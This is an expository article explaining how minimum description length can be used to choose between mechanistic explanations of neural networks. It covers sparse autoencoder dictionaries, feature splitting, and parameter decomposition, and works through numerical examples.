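# Minimum description length as a criterion for choosing between mechanistic explanations of neural networks

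## What does it mean to measure an explanation of a neural network in bits?

Minimum description length (MDL) is a rule for choosing between hypotheses. It selects the one with the lowest total of the bits needed to state the hypothesis and the bits needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. Jorma Rissanen developed the rule for statistics in a series of papers from 1978 on, as Peter Grünwald recounts in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. More recently, researchers have applied it to mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of the internal steps by which a trained neural network produces its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for such explanations, as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

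Researchers need a rule of this kind because several explanations can fit the same network about equally well. This has happened with networks trained to combine permutations. Such a network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that these networks turn each permutation into a matrix and, in effect, multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined the same task and explained the mechanism in terms of cosets instead, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the full set of permutations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the two mechanisms mutually inconsistent and point out that without systematic criteria, researchers must rely largely on taste to choose between them.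 Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed and proposed a third account that partly unites them.

That dispute moved forward because somebody found a better explanation, but more testing will not always narrow the candidates to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list and check every candidate explanation. Several different parts of the same network could reproduce its behaviour, a single part could be interpreted in several ways, and several algorithms passed the usual causal tests. If that happens in networks of a few neurons, fit alone is unlikely to single out one explanation of a large network.

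Simplicity is the traditional tie-breaker between explanations, but the word covers more than one quantity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish parsimony (how many entities an explanation posits), conciseness (how many bits it takes to state), and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it). Under parsimony, a huge component and a tiny one each count as one entity. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, because no program can find the shortest program for every input. Conciseness is description length, which one can compute after choosing a code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list virtues unrelated to length, including the power to predict new observations.

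### Weights, features and circuits

A neural network computes its output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input, so they change with the input. A typical layer multiplies the incoming activations by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron.

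A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions in the space of activations that are each taken to represent one property of the input. A layer with 1,000 neurons can represent far more than 1,000 features if their directions overlap slightly, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. This is called superposition. Researchers study it in toy models that must compress many input features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them.

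A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour, such as closing a bracket. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means removing or weakening some part of the network and seeing whether the output changes. If the output does not change, that part was not necessary for that input, at least while everything else was in place.

A neuron-by-neuron description of a neural network is always available as a complete explanation of it. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) grant that such a description is perfectly accurate, but object that it is longer than necessary and that each neuron has several functions. For a language model with 67 million parameters, which is small by current standards, the description takes about 1.07 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. A useful explanation should take far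 fewer, and working out how many fewer requires a way to count the bits in an explanation.

### Codes and the two-part message

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to everything a sender might send, so that the receiver can always tell where one string ends and the next begins. The description length of a thing is the length of its string. Grünwald gives the example of a sequence of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001. A one-line program prints it, so it has a short description. The results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly have no short description, because there are far fewer short strings than possible sequences. For any code fixed in advance, the chance that it saves more than 20 bits on such a sequence is below one in a million.

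The code must be chosen before the tosses are known. Otherwise, anyone can design a code in which the single digit 1 stands for exactly the observed sequence, and the saving is not real. The same caution applies to explanations of networks, because the researcher usually both chooses the code and has already seen the network.

Codes and probabilities are two views of one object. For any probability distribution P there is a code that spends about −log₂ P(x) bits on the outcome x, and every code corresponds to some distribution in the same way. Likely outcomes get short strings. Four equally likely messages take two bits each. If the outcomes really do occur with the probabilities P, no other code does better on average, and that best average is the entropy:

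H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Suppose 1,000 yes/no events come out "yes" 100 times. One digit per event takes 1,000 bits. A code built for a probability of 0.1 charges −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits, for each yes, and −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, for each no. The hundred yeses cost 332 bits and the nine hundred noes 137, so the whole record takes about 469. (No single event can have a string 0.152 bits long. The code covers the sequence as a whole, and rounding adds at most one bit to the total.)

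The receiver cannot decode the message without the probability. The sender can give it as the number of yeses, which has 1,001 possible values and so takes about 10 bits, for a total of 479. Grünwald shows that for n events the sender only needs to choose among probabilities spaced roughly 1/√n apart, which takes ½ log₂ n bits, here about 5, plus a small constant. But too rough a probability makes the message longer, and a code built for a probability of 0.2 would need 522 bits for the same events.

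What the sender has transmitted is a two-part code, a message that first states a model and then states the data with the model's help:

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model)

Reducing one of the two terms tends to increase the other. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point and leaves no errors, but it has many coefficients to encode. The sum is usually smallest for a fairly simple curve between these extremes, which misses most points by a little. MDL therefore penalises overfitting without a separate rule against it.

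The second term is less controversial because, given a model that assigns probabilities, the code with lengths −log₂ P is the natural choice. The first term depends on how one chooses to encode models. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that encoding a neural network's millions of real-valued parameters requires rounding them, and that the chosen precision shifts the balance between the two terms. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) also notes how much freedom there is in specifying a two-part code. A later section discusses how far that freedom can change which explanation is shortest.

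### Describing something already known in full

In the yes/no example, 469 bits remain after applying the model. Rissanen called such a remainder noise, meaning only the bits left over under the current model. Another model might reduce them. If the yeses had fallen on every tenth event, a short rule would have replaced nearly all 469 bits. With real-world data, though, people are often content to stop looking for a better model, because measurements contain errors that nobody expects a law to predict.

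There is no such excuse when an explanation disagrees with a trained network. Every weight is recorded, and anyone with a copy of the network can run it on any input as often as they like and read each activation, so a disagreement means the explanation has left something out.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, draw a practical conclusion from this. They begin with the two-part sum, putting the network's behaviour in the place of the data and the explanation in the place of the model. The first term then measures how complex the explanation is, and the second how much correction it needs. Since the target is known exactly, they argue, one can pull the terms apart: fix the largest error an explanation may make, and look for the shortest explanation that stays within it. In symbols, for an explanation E and a tolerance ε:

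minimise L(E) subject to error(E) ≤ ε

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) defines minimum description length for explanations of activations in nearly the same terms. Without the correction term, some limit of this kind is necessary, because the shortest possible explanation is an empty one.

Which explanation is chosen can depend on the tolerance. For example, a network might label the numbers from 0 to 999 with yes or no. It answers yes above 500, except on multiples of 17, and it breaks these rules on four other numbers. An explanation that gives only the threshold might take 15 bits. It is wrong on 33 numbers, which are the 29 multiples of 17 above 500 and the four strays. A second explanation adds the exception for multiples of 17, takes 30 bits, and is wrong only on the four strays. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, both explanations qualify, and the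 first is chosen because it is shorter. At 1 per cent, only the second qualifies. At zero, the second explanation must also list the four strays, at about 10 bits each, which brings it to about 70 bits.

The original two-part sum, with no tolerance, would have chosen the second explanation, because the first takes about 345 bits (15 bits plus the bits for 33 corrections) and the second takes 70. The two procedures can therefore choose different explanations. The drawback of the looser tolerance is that, at 5 per cent, the explanation leaves out the multiples of 17, although the network treats them differently and somebody might care a good deal about those numbers.

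The error tolerance can also be defined in more than one way, and an explanation may meet it under one definition but not another. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the error to be either the distance between the true and reconstructed activations or the damage to the network's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original. Gauderis and colleagues add that one must choose which inputs to measure the error on, and that inputs where someone has intervened inside the network are a stricter test than ordinary text.

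In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) accept leaving out parts of a network that affect the output only in exceedingly rare cases, when someone removes a very particular combination of components on a very particular input. They concede that a description without those parts is not completely faithful, but say it is far shorter and predicts almost everything anyone would ask of it. They would like future methods to supply a range of descriptions, from short and rough to long and exact, instead of one at a fixed cut-off. That seems the sounder way to report a result, since giving only the best description at one tolerance hides how close the alternatives came.

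### Four things one might describe

"The description length of a network" is still ambiguous because one could describe at least four things: the activations, the parameters, the input-output behaviour, and the computation that leads from input to output. A short description of one is not necessarily a short description of another.

Suppose a network has random weights, except in its last layer, where every parameter is zero. Its behaviour takes only a few bits to describe, because it outputs zero for every input. The parameters outside the last layer must be sent at full length, since no code can be expected to shorten random numbers. The activations in the middle layers vary from input to input with no apparent pattern, so they also take many bits to describe to a receiver who does not have the weights. Yet the computation behind the output is trivial, because the last layer multiplies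 its inputs by zero.

The same gap appears in the trained permutation networks. When such a network answers every question correctly, the short sentence "it outputs the product of the two permutations" describes its behaviour. The matrix account and the coset account both agree with that sentence, so they would tie in a ranking based on behaviour alone.

An explanation can be faithful to a network in two ways. Behavioural faithfulness is agreement between the explanation's outputs and the network's. Mechanistic faithfulness is agreement between their internal steps. Gauderis and colleagues call this second kind explanatory faithfulness and test it by comparing intermediate activations layer by layer. Braun and colleagues observe that different parameters may produce the same behaviour, so matching outputs do not show that an explanation describes the parameters of this particular network.

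Bushnaq and colleagues construct an extreme example. For every input in the training data, they invent a separate set of parameters that gives the right output on that input, and treat it as the only component in use there. They then add one last component, which is never used, so that all the components sum to the network's true parameters. Each input now has a one-component explanation with perfect output, but together these explanations are a lookup table. The table has no bearing on how the network computes anything, and it fails on inputs it doesn't contain. It looks like a short explanation only if one counts just the components in use on each input. A full two-part count would also include the bits needed to specify the components themselves, and there is one for every training example.

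Most methods describe activations or parameters, because those are lists of numbers and the bits are easy to count. Methods that build a dictionary of features are designed to give short descriptions of activations, which list the entries that are active on an input and how strongly. The best known of these is the sparse autoencoder, which the next section covers. Methods that split up the weights are designed to give short descriptions of the parameters in use on an input. Researchers ultimately want to describe the computation, meaning the nonlinear steps that turn inputs into activations and activations into outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose method works on parameters, say that the length they minimise is only a proxy for this, and that measuring the simplicity of a component's computation in a principled, general way remains an open problem.

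## How does description length choose between dictionaries of features?

A dictionary of features is a list of directions in a network's activation space. With a good dictionary, a weighted sum of a few entries approximates any activation the network produces. Researchers can train many dictionaries for the same network, with sizes from under a thousand entries to nearly a hundred thousand. They usually compare dictionaries by reconstruction error and the number of entries used. Description length also accounts for the dictionary's size, which can change which dictionary ranks best.

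### Sparse autoencoders and their penalties

The problem is older than research on language models. Barez and colleagues trace it to neuroscientists who proposed that brains represent a scene with a few basis signals at a time. Engineers in signal processing worked on the same problem, using overcomplete dictionaries, which have more entries than the signal has dimensions. The task is to find a dictionary W, and a list of coefficients z for each signal h, such that

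h ≈ Wz, with most entries of z equal to zero

Older methods search for the best z separately for each h, which takes too long on the activations of a modern language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small trained network. Its encoder computes z by multiplying h by a matrix, adding a constant to each entry and setting most entries to zero. Its decoder multiplies z by the dictionary to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h.

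L0, the number of nonzero coefficients, is awkward to train on because it changes only in jumps. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two ways round this. One is to penalise the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, written ‖z‖₁ and known as the L1 penalty:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A larger λ pushes more coefficients to exactly zero but worsens the reconstruction. The other method, TopK, has no penalty. Its encoder keeps the K largest coefficients and zeroes the rest, so the researcher sets L0 directly. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average L0 over a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.

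To find out what an entry stands for, a researcher or, more often, another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. Entries in early SAEs stood for things such as Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. Peng and colleagues also review evidence that, on 113 yes/no classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the original activations. They conclude that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody had specified than to acting on known ones.

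When two SAEs reconstruct activations equally well, researchers usually prefer the one with the lower L0. If the dictionary could grow without limit, however, it could become a lookup table that stores every activation in the dataset as its own entry. Each input would then use one entry, giving an L0 of 1 and zero error. Real SAEs stay well short of this because researchers fix the number of entries in advance, but L0 gives them no reason to choose that number over a larger one.

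### Charging for the size of the dictionary

Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle*, had already used description length to remove such hand-set choices from dictionary learning. They tested the method on denoising images and on classification, and developed it further in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011).

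The AI company Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the idea to interpretability in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal notes. Bricken, Batson and colleagues suggested that features might be defined as the simplest factorisation of the activations, the one that needs the fewest bits for the coefficients and the dictionary together. They tested this on artificial data with a known number of features. When they plotted error against total bits, the curve turned back on itself at the correct dictionary size. They called this a "bounce", and wrote that finding one in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist. They asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

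Ayonrinde and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for SAEs. In their setting, a sender transmits activations with a two-part code, giving the decoder once and then the coefficients for each activation. Over a large dataset the cost of the decoder becomes negligible, they argue, so they count only the coefficients. For each active feature the sender gives its value, at B bits, and its position in a dictionary of D entries, at log₂ D bits:

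description length ≲ L0 (B + log₂ D)

Doubling the dictionary therefore adds one bit for every active feature. This is an upper bound, partly because a list of names also conveys an order, which the receiver doesn't need.

The main example is GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) with 768 numbers per layer. A public SAE for its eighth layer has 25,000 entries and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per value, the formula gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Naming the 65 entries as an unordered set would reduce this to about 1,100 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly, at the same 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

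Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the sparse extreme with a hypothetical dictionary that has one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the dictionary has 50,257¹²⁸ entries, and specifying one takes about 1,999 bits. They report a total of 13,993 bits per token, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7, but their formula adds the two numbers, giving about 2,006. The SAE's description is still shorter, but by a much smaller margin than the reported total implies.

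Most of those sequences will never occur, though, and a table needs rows only for tokens that do. With a dataset of a billion tokens and one row for each, naming a row takes 30 bits. By the formula, the table then costs 37 bits per token, far less than the SAE. A charge of log₂ D is too weak to exclude a lookup table. The cost that excludes it is the cost of the dictionary itself, which the formula leaves out:

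| Code | Bits per token for the activations | Bits per token for the dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 entries | 1,405 | 0.13 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| Table with one row per token | 37 | 5,376 | 5,413 |

The SAE's dictionary has 25,000 entries of 768 numbers. At 7 bits per number, that is 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues are right that this is negligible. But the table grows with the data, so its length per token never falls, and in total it is slightly longer than the raw activations.

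The SAE's fourfold saving over raw activations nearly disappears if both codes are allowed to lose the same amount of information. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that their SAE loses some, since it captures 93 per cent of the variance in the activations. If a code for the raw activations may also lose 7 per cent, an ideal one needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) bits per number, or about 1.9, which comes to 1,473 bits for all 768 numbers. The better argument for the SAE is that people may be able to read its features one at a time, which they can't do with the output of an ideal compressor.

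### Reading features one at a time

Ayonrinde and colleagues make this a condition on explanations, which they call independent additivity. An explanation satisfies it if the explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of the explanations of each:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

If one feature stands for "red" and another for "car", someone who knows both should understand an input that activates both. Otherwise, a reader would have to study combinations of features, and 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs.

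The condition restricts the decoder. An ordinary SAE satisfies it because its decoder adds up one vector per active feature. A decoder that combined features in more complicated ways might compress the activations further, but nobody could tell what a feature contributes without checking the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues do allow features to form small trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is. They allow this because a reader can still understand each tree separately.

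If features must make sense separately, the sender should encode them separately, so the total description length is a sum over features. Encoding a feature that is either on or off takes an average of H(p) bits, where p is the probability that the feature is on and H(p) is the entropy of that yes/no event. At p = 0.1, this is 0.469 bits.

If features have graded values, we can round them and use the entropy of the results, including zeros. This is more exact than the earlier bound because frequent values get shorter strings.

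### A trial on handwritten digits

The selection procedure has five steps:

1. Set a tolerance for the error, measured on the activations or on the network's predictions.
2. Train a set of SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 values that all meet it.
3. Round the coefficients as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Add up the entropies of the rounded coefficients, feature by feature.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

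Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, typically for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and aimed for a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding each nonzero coefficient to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001, roughly as much as it already varied between the SAEs.

With small dictionaries and a high L0, the features were small fragments that could belong to many digits, or patterns spread over the image. Most of the bits were used for the values of the many active features. With very large dictionaries and a low L0, the features looked like whole digits from the dataset, and most of the bits were used to identify which features were active. The dictionary that gave the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

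Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, and nothing in the procedure specified them. The evidence is limited, though, because Ayonrinde and colleagues trained the SAEs on images rather than on a network's activations, judged the features by looking at a sample, and reported the minimum at only one tolerance.

### When one feature becomes several

Larger dictionaries tend to split a feature from a smaller dictionary into several. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported this in a one-layer language model and called it feature splitting. One of their features responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it became three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. Such a split may reveal a real distinction, but Bricken and colleagues also found dozens of features for the letter P in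 different contexts, which Ayonrinde and colleagues regard as a waste of dictionary entries.

L0 always favours splitting features that sometimes occur together into mutually exclusive ones. Take two such on/off features, A and B. A dictionary with just these two uses both entries when both features are present. A dictionary with three mutually exclusive features ("A only", "B only" and "A and B") reconstructs the same activations but never uses more than one entry, so its L0 is lower.

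The number of bits depends on how often that happens. The table gives the costs in bits per input, with a last column for a sender who encodes the features jointly:

| A and B both present | Dictionary | L0 | Features coded separately | Features coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | two features | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | three features | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
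| 8% of inputs | two features | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.680 |
| 8% of inputs | three features | 0.12 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

When A and B are independent, splitting lowers L0 but takes more bits, so description length favours the two original features. When they usually occur together, the three-feature dictionary gives a much shorter description. The description lengths are equal when A and B occur together in about 2.5 per cent of inputs, two and a half times the rate expected by chance. Ayonrinde and colleagues present this as a concrete criterion for when to accept a split.

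The last column shows that the criterion prefers one dictionary over the other only because the sender encodes each feature separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations: neither, A only, B only, and both. A joint code gives each situation one string, so its length is the same for either dictionary. When three mutually exclusive features are encoded separately, the sender must use bits to indicate that "A only" is inactive, even if the receiver already knows that "A and B" is active. When two features that usually occur together are encoded separately, the sender uses nearly twice as many bits to convey the same information.

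In this example, the activations alone favour neither dictionary, except that a third entry adds a small, one-time amount to the description length. Someone who rejects independent additivity, the requirement that features be readable separately, therefore has no reason to accept the conclusion about splitting.

Separate coding can also favour the dictionary that seems less natural. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents shapes in three colours and three forms. A small SAE might learn six features, such as "blue" and "square", and use two for each shape. A larger one might learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use one for each shape. The paper gives this as a case where a sparsity penalty rewards composite features over basic ones.

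Counting bits does not correct it. If the nine combinations are equally likely, the six basic features take 6 × H(1/3), or 5.51 bits per input, when coded separately. The nine composite features take 9 × H(1/9), or 4.53 bits. With 768 numbers per entry at 7 bits each, this saving would offset the three additional entries after about 16,400 inputs. Colour and shape are statistically independent here, as A and B were when the basic features gave the shorter description, but the colours also exclude one another. Coding the basic features separately therefore uses bits to tell a receiver who already knows that the shape is blue that it is neither red nor green.

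If the sender instead treats colour as one three-way choice and shape as another, the message shortens to 1.58 + 1.58, or 3.17 bits. A joint code for the nine combinations uses the same number of bits but needs nine entries rather than six. The basic features therefore give the shortest description once the code includes the fact that colours form a group.

### Features that depend on other features

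Ayonrinde and colleagues work through a similar case with "animal" and "bird". Every bird is an animal, so an ordinary SAE tends to learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which are never active together. L0 is then p(A), the probability of an animal. The alternative is a small tree. The sender first reports whether there is an animal, and only if there is one reports whether it is a bird:

description length = H(p(A)) + p(A) × H(p(B|A))

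Suppose half of all inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds. The tree takes 1.5 bits per input, and the two exclusive features take 1.62. The tree's code is never longer, because it codes the two facts jointly, which never takes more bits than coding them separately.

L0 ranks them in the opposite order. In the tree, a bird activates two features, so the expected L0 is p(A) + p(B), which is 0.75 here, compared with 0.5 for the exclusive features. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give this as p(A) + p(B|A), which would be 1.0, because it counts the child feature as if the parent were always active.) Someone who minimises L0 would never choose the tree, even though it takes fewer bits and matches how people think about birds.

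Fel, Jacobs and colleagues tested grouped features on a real network, the vision model DINOv3, in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). Their dictionaries consist of blocks, each holding a few directions that switch on and off together. An ordinary SAE is the special case with one direction per block. A block suits a property that varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve. In an older vision model, InceptionV1, a single block covered the full circle of orientations, whereas SAE features each covered a narrow range.

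To compare block sizes, they count the bits for an activation x in four parts:

L(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(W)/N

The first part encodes which k of the G blocks are active, where C(G, k) is the number of possible choices. L(z) is the number of bits needed to encode the coefficients inside those blocks, and L(r) is the number needed to correct the reconstruction until the remaining error is within the tolerance. The last part divides the dictionary's description length among the N activations it is used to encode. Blocks save the most bits in the first part. Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block holds three directions, an SAE would need about 497 bits to pick out the same 48 directions individually from 24,576.

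To justify their choice of tolerance, they coarsened DINOv3's activations step by step and measured when the activations stopped being useful. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly fell until 20 per cent of the variance was lost, but performance on depth estimation held up only to about 10 per cent. At the 20 per cent level, one of their three block designs took fewer bits than the ordinary SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, with the minimum at two to four dimensions per block.

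The support for a particular block size is weaker. In another of the three designs, the minimum fell anywhere from one dimension (the ordinary SAE) to three. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and take only the direction of the effect as reliable. A separate measurement is consistent with that direction. When they allowed blocks up to 16 dimensions, the average block effectively used only about three.

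### When L0 is set too low

MDL is meant to find a good balance between dictionary size and L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) object that it can't choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size. The procedure compares SAEs with nearly equal error, but at a fixed size, changing L0 also changes the error. The four-part code avoids this problem because it counts the bits needed to encode the remaining error, so it can compare SAEs with different amounts of error.

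More seriously, their experiments showed that an SAE can mix features together when its L0 is too low. They built artificial activations from 50 known features with random correlations between them, and an average of 11 features were active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. One with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them correctly, but with an L0 of 5, every dictionary entry was a mixture of several true features.

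The mixtures persisted because they reduced the error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. If features often occur together, an entry that includes part of each can partly reconstruct the ones the SAE can't activate separately within its L0 limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

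A limit on error does not by itself prevent this, because a loose limit can select the wrong dictionary even when a correct one is available. If any error up to 2.73 is accepted, the mixed dictionary qualifies with 5 active features per input, while the true one needs more than 5. Both have 50 entries, so the mixed dictionary gives the shorter description under the formula L0 (B + log₂ D). If the limit is close to zero, the mixed dictionary no longer qualifies with 5 active features, and the true one qualifies with 11.

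Nobody knows the true L0 for real language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the dictionary's entries overlap, since mixtures of the same features tend to point in similar directions. For SAEs with 32,768 entries on two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers built on the features also performed best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution that their measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one.

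Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work out when mixing pays. They treat L0 as the length of the message and assume that sender and receiver already share the dictionary. (*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of the coefficients' sizes as the length instead.) In their simplest case there are three concepts, i, j and k, and a dictionary with room for two entries. The choice is between an entry for j alone and a merged entry for i and j together. If both entries may be active at once, the merged one gives the lower error exactly when

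p(j with i) > p(j without i)

The merged entry can therefore win even when i and j are uncorrelated. If i is present in 60 per cent of inputs and j is independent of it, j will still occur with i more often than without it. The result assumes, among other strong simplifications, that concepts are either fully present or absent and point in perpendicular directions. Under these assumptions, Mencattini and colleagues conclude that improving the SAE can't reduce mixing without increasing L0 or error, and that one would have to change its training data instead.

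The A and B example shows that counting bits would not remove the incentive to merge features either. When the two features occurred together in 8 per cent of inputs, the dictionary with a merged entry took 0.685 bits, compared with 0.938 for the one without. Features must occur together more often for merging to reduce description length than for it to reduce L0, but merging still shortens the description when they occur together often enough.

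### Training for short descriptions

Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length only to choose among SAEs they have already trained, and they list the compute needed to train so many as a limitation. They suggest adding the entropy to the training loss. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) comes close to this with a loss that has three terms, for the error, the coefficients, and the dictionary entries in use. Each entry adds to the third term the largest coefficient it takes on any input, so an entry that is never active adds nothing. One can interpret the terms as the lengths of the corrections, the coefficients and the dictionary. The loss discourages adding an entry that only a few inputs would use, although it does not literally count bits.

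Nested dictionaries address splitting without counting bits. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a single SAE contains several dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest might be the first 1,000 entries and the next the first 4,000, and each must reconstruct the activations using only its own entries. This favors general features in the early entries. If "animal" turned into "animal other than a bird", the smallest dictionary could not represent birds.

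The result is a series of descriptions from rough to detailed, so the researcher need not commit to one size before training. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these SAEs tend to do best or nearly best at tasks such as removing a chosen concept from a network, and keep their performance as the dictionary grows. But the same useful features may not reappear in another training run.

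### Dictionaries without a canonical size

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the true features of a network. To test this, Leask and colleagues asked whether SAE features are complete and whether they are atomic, meaning they do not break down into smaller ones. They used eight SAEs, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 small.

Researchers tested whether a smaller SAE's dictionary was complete by adding entries from a larger SAE and measuring the reconstruction error. Entries unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Entries that closely resembled existing ones usually increased it, because the combined SAE then counted the same information twice. The error fell again once the researchers removed the existing versions. A larger dictionary thus contains both new features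 and reworked versions of old ones.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary entries of the first to see whether features are atomic. A feature for "Einstein" broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The pieces often resembled entries in smaller SAEs. They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and advise researchers to try several sizes and see which suits their task.

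Description length makes the choice of dictionary size less arbitrary, because one size gives the shortest description for a given code and tolerance. It could also justify the "Einstein" entry. If "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" occur together often enough, a separate entry saves bits, as it did for A and B, and "Einstein" is a perfectly good concept. But the best size changes with the tolerance, and the shallow minima in DINOv3 suggest that neighbouring sizes may give almost equally short descriptions. A clear minimum in a language model would be stronger evidence for a natural size, but the MNIST trial used images of digits.

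Fixing a dictionary's size and L0 does not determine its features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that training the same SAE twice on the same data may yield different concepts and coefficients. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measures the agreement between training runs on Pythia-160M, a small language model. At an L0 of about 32, TopK SAEs captured more of the variance than L1-style SAEs (90 per cent against 84), but their dictionaries agreed less from run to run (0.78 against 0.82 on one measure). The formula L0 (B + log₂ D) gives two runs with the same settings the same length, so it can't be used to choose between their dictionaries. The entropies could break the tie, but probably by a small margin.

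Two dictionaries that tie on L0 and error can also preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this with a two-dimensional example. Two reconstructions have the same error and use one feature per input, but each better preserves some property predictable from the original activations. Squared error measures only the size of the difference between the reconstruction and the original, regardless of which properties are lost.

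Deshpande then added a term to the training loss that penalises changes in what a linear formula can predict from the activations. In three pairs of SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, the term reduced those changes by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent, with nearly the same reconstruction error and a slightly lower L0. But the new SAEs did worse on a test of whether GPT-2 could still identify who receives something in a sentence. A researcher who wants the shortest dictionary that preserves a particular ability therefore has to set the error tolerance by measuring performance on that ability, because equal squared error does not ensure that the ability is preserved.

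## How is description length turned into a training loss for splitting up a network's parameters?

A dictionary of features describes a network's activations but not the weights that compute them. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a research post from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares this to studying a program through the values of its variables without reading the source code. In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method that splits up the weights themselves. They derived its training loss from a count of bits.

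### Components that add up to the network

A network's weights form one long vector, θ*. APD looks for vectors of the same length, called parameter components, P₁, P₂, …, P_C, that sum to θ*. A component can have nonzero entries anywhere, so it can represent a mechanism that spans neurons and layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact "the sky is blue" across several neurons in several layers. They contend that a single vector of weights holds this fact, even though no single neuron or layer does.

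Splitting up weights may also remove the problem of choosing how many components to use. A larger dictionary can always split features more finely, even for a layer that only multiplies its input by one matrix. Braun and colleagues argue that weight components can't keep being split in this way, because they must add up to the original matrix.

They make three demands:

1. The components add up to the network's weights.
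2. As few components as possible are in use on any one input.
3. Each component is as simple as possible.

The first demand, called faithfulness, is much weaker than mechanistic faithfulness, because many sets of vectors unrelated to the network's computation also add up to θ*. Without the third demand, the whole network would qualify as a single component.

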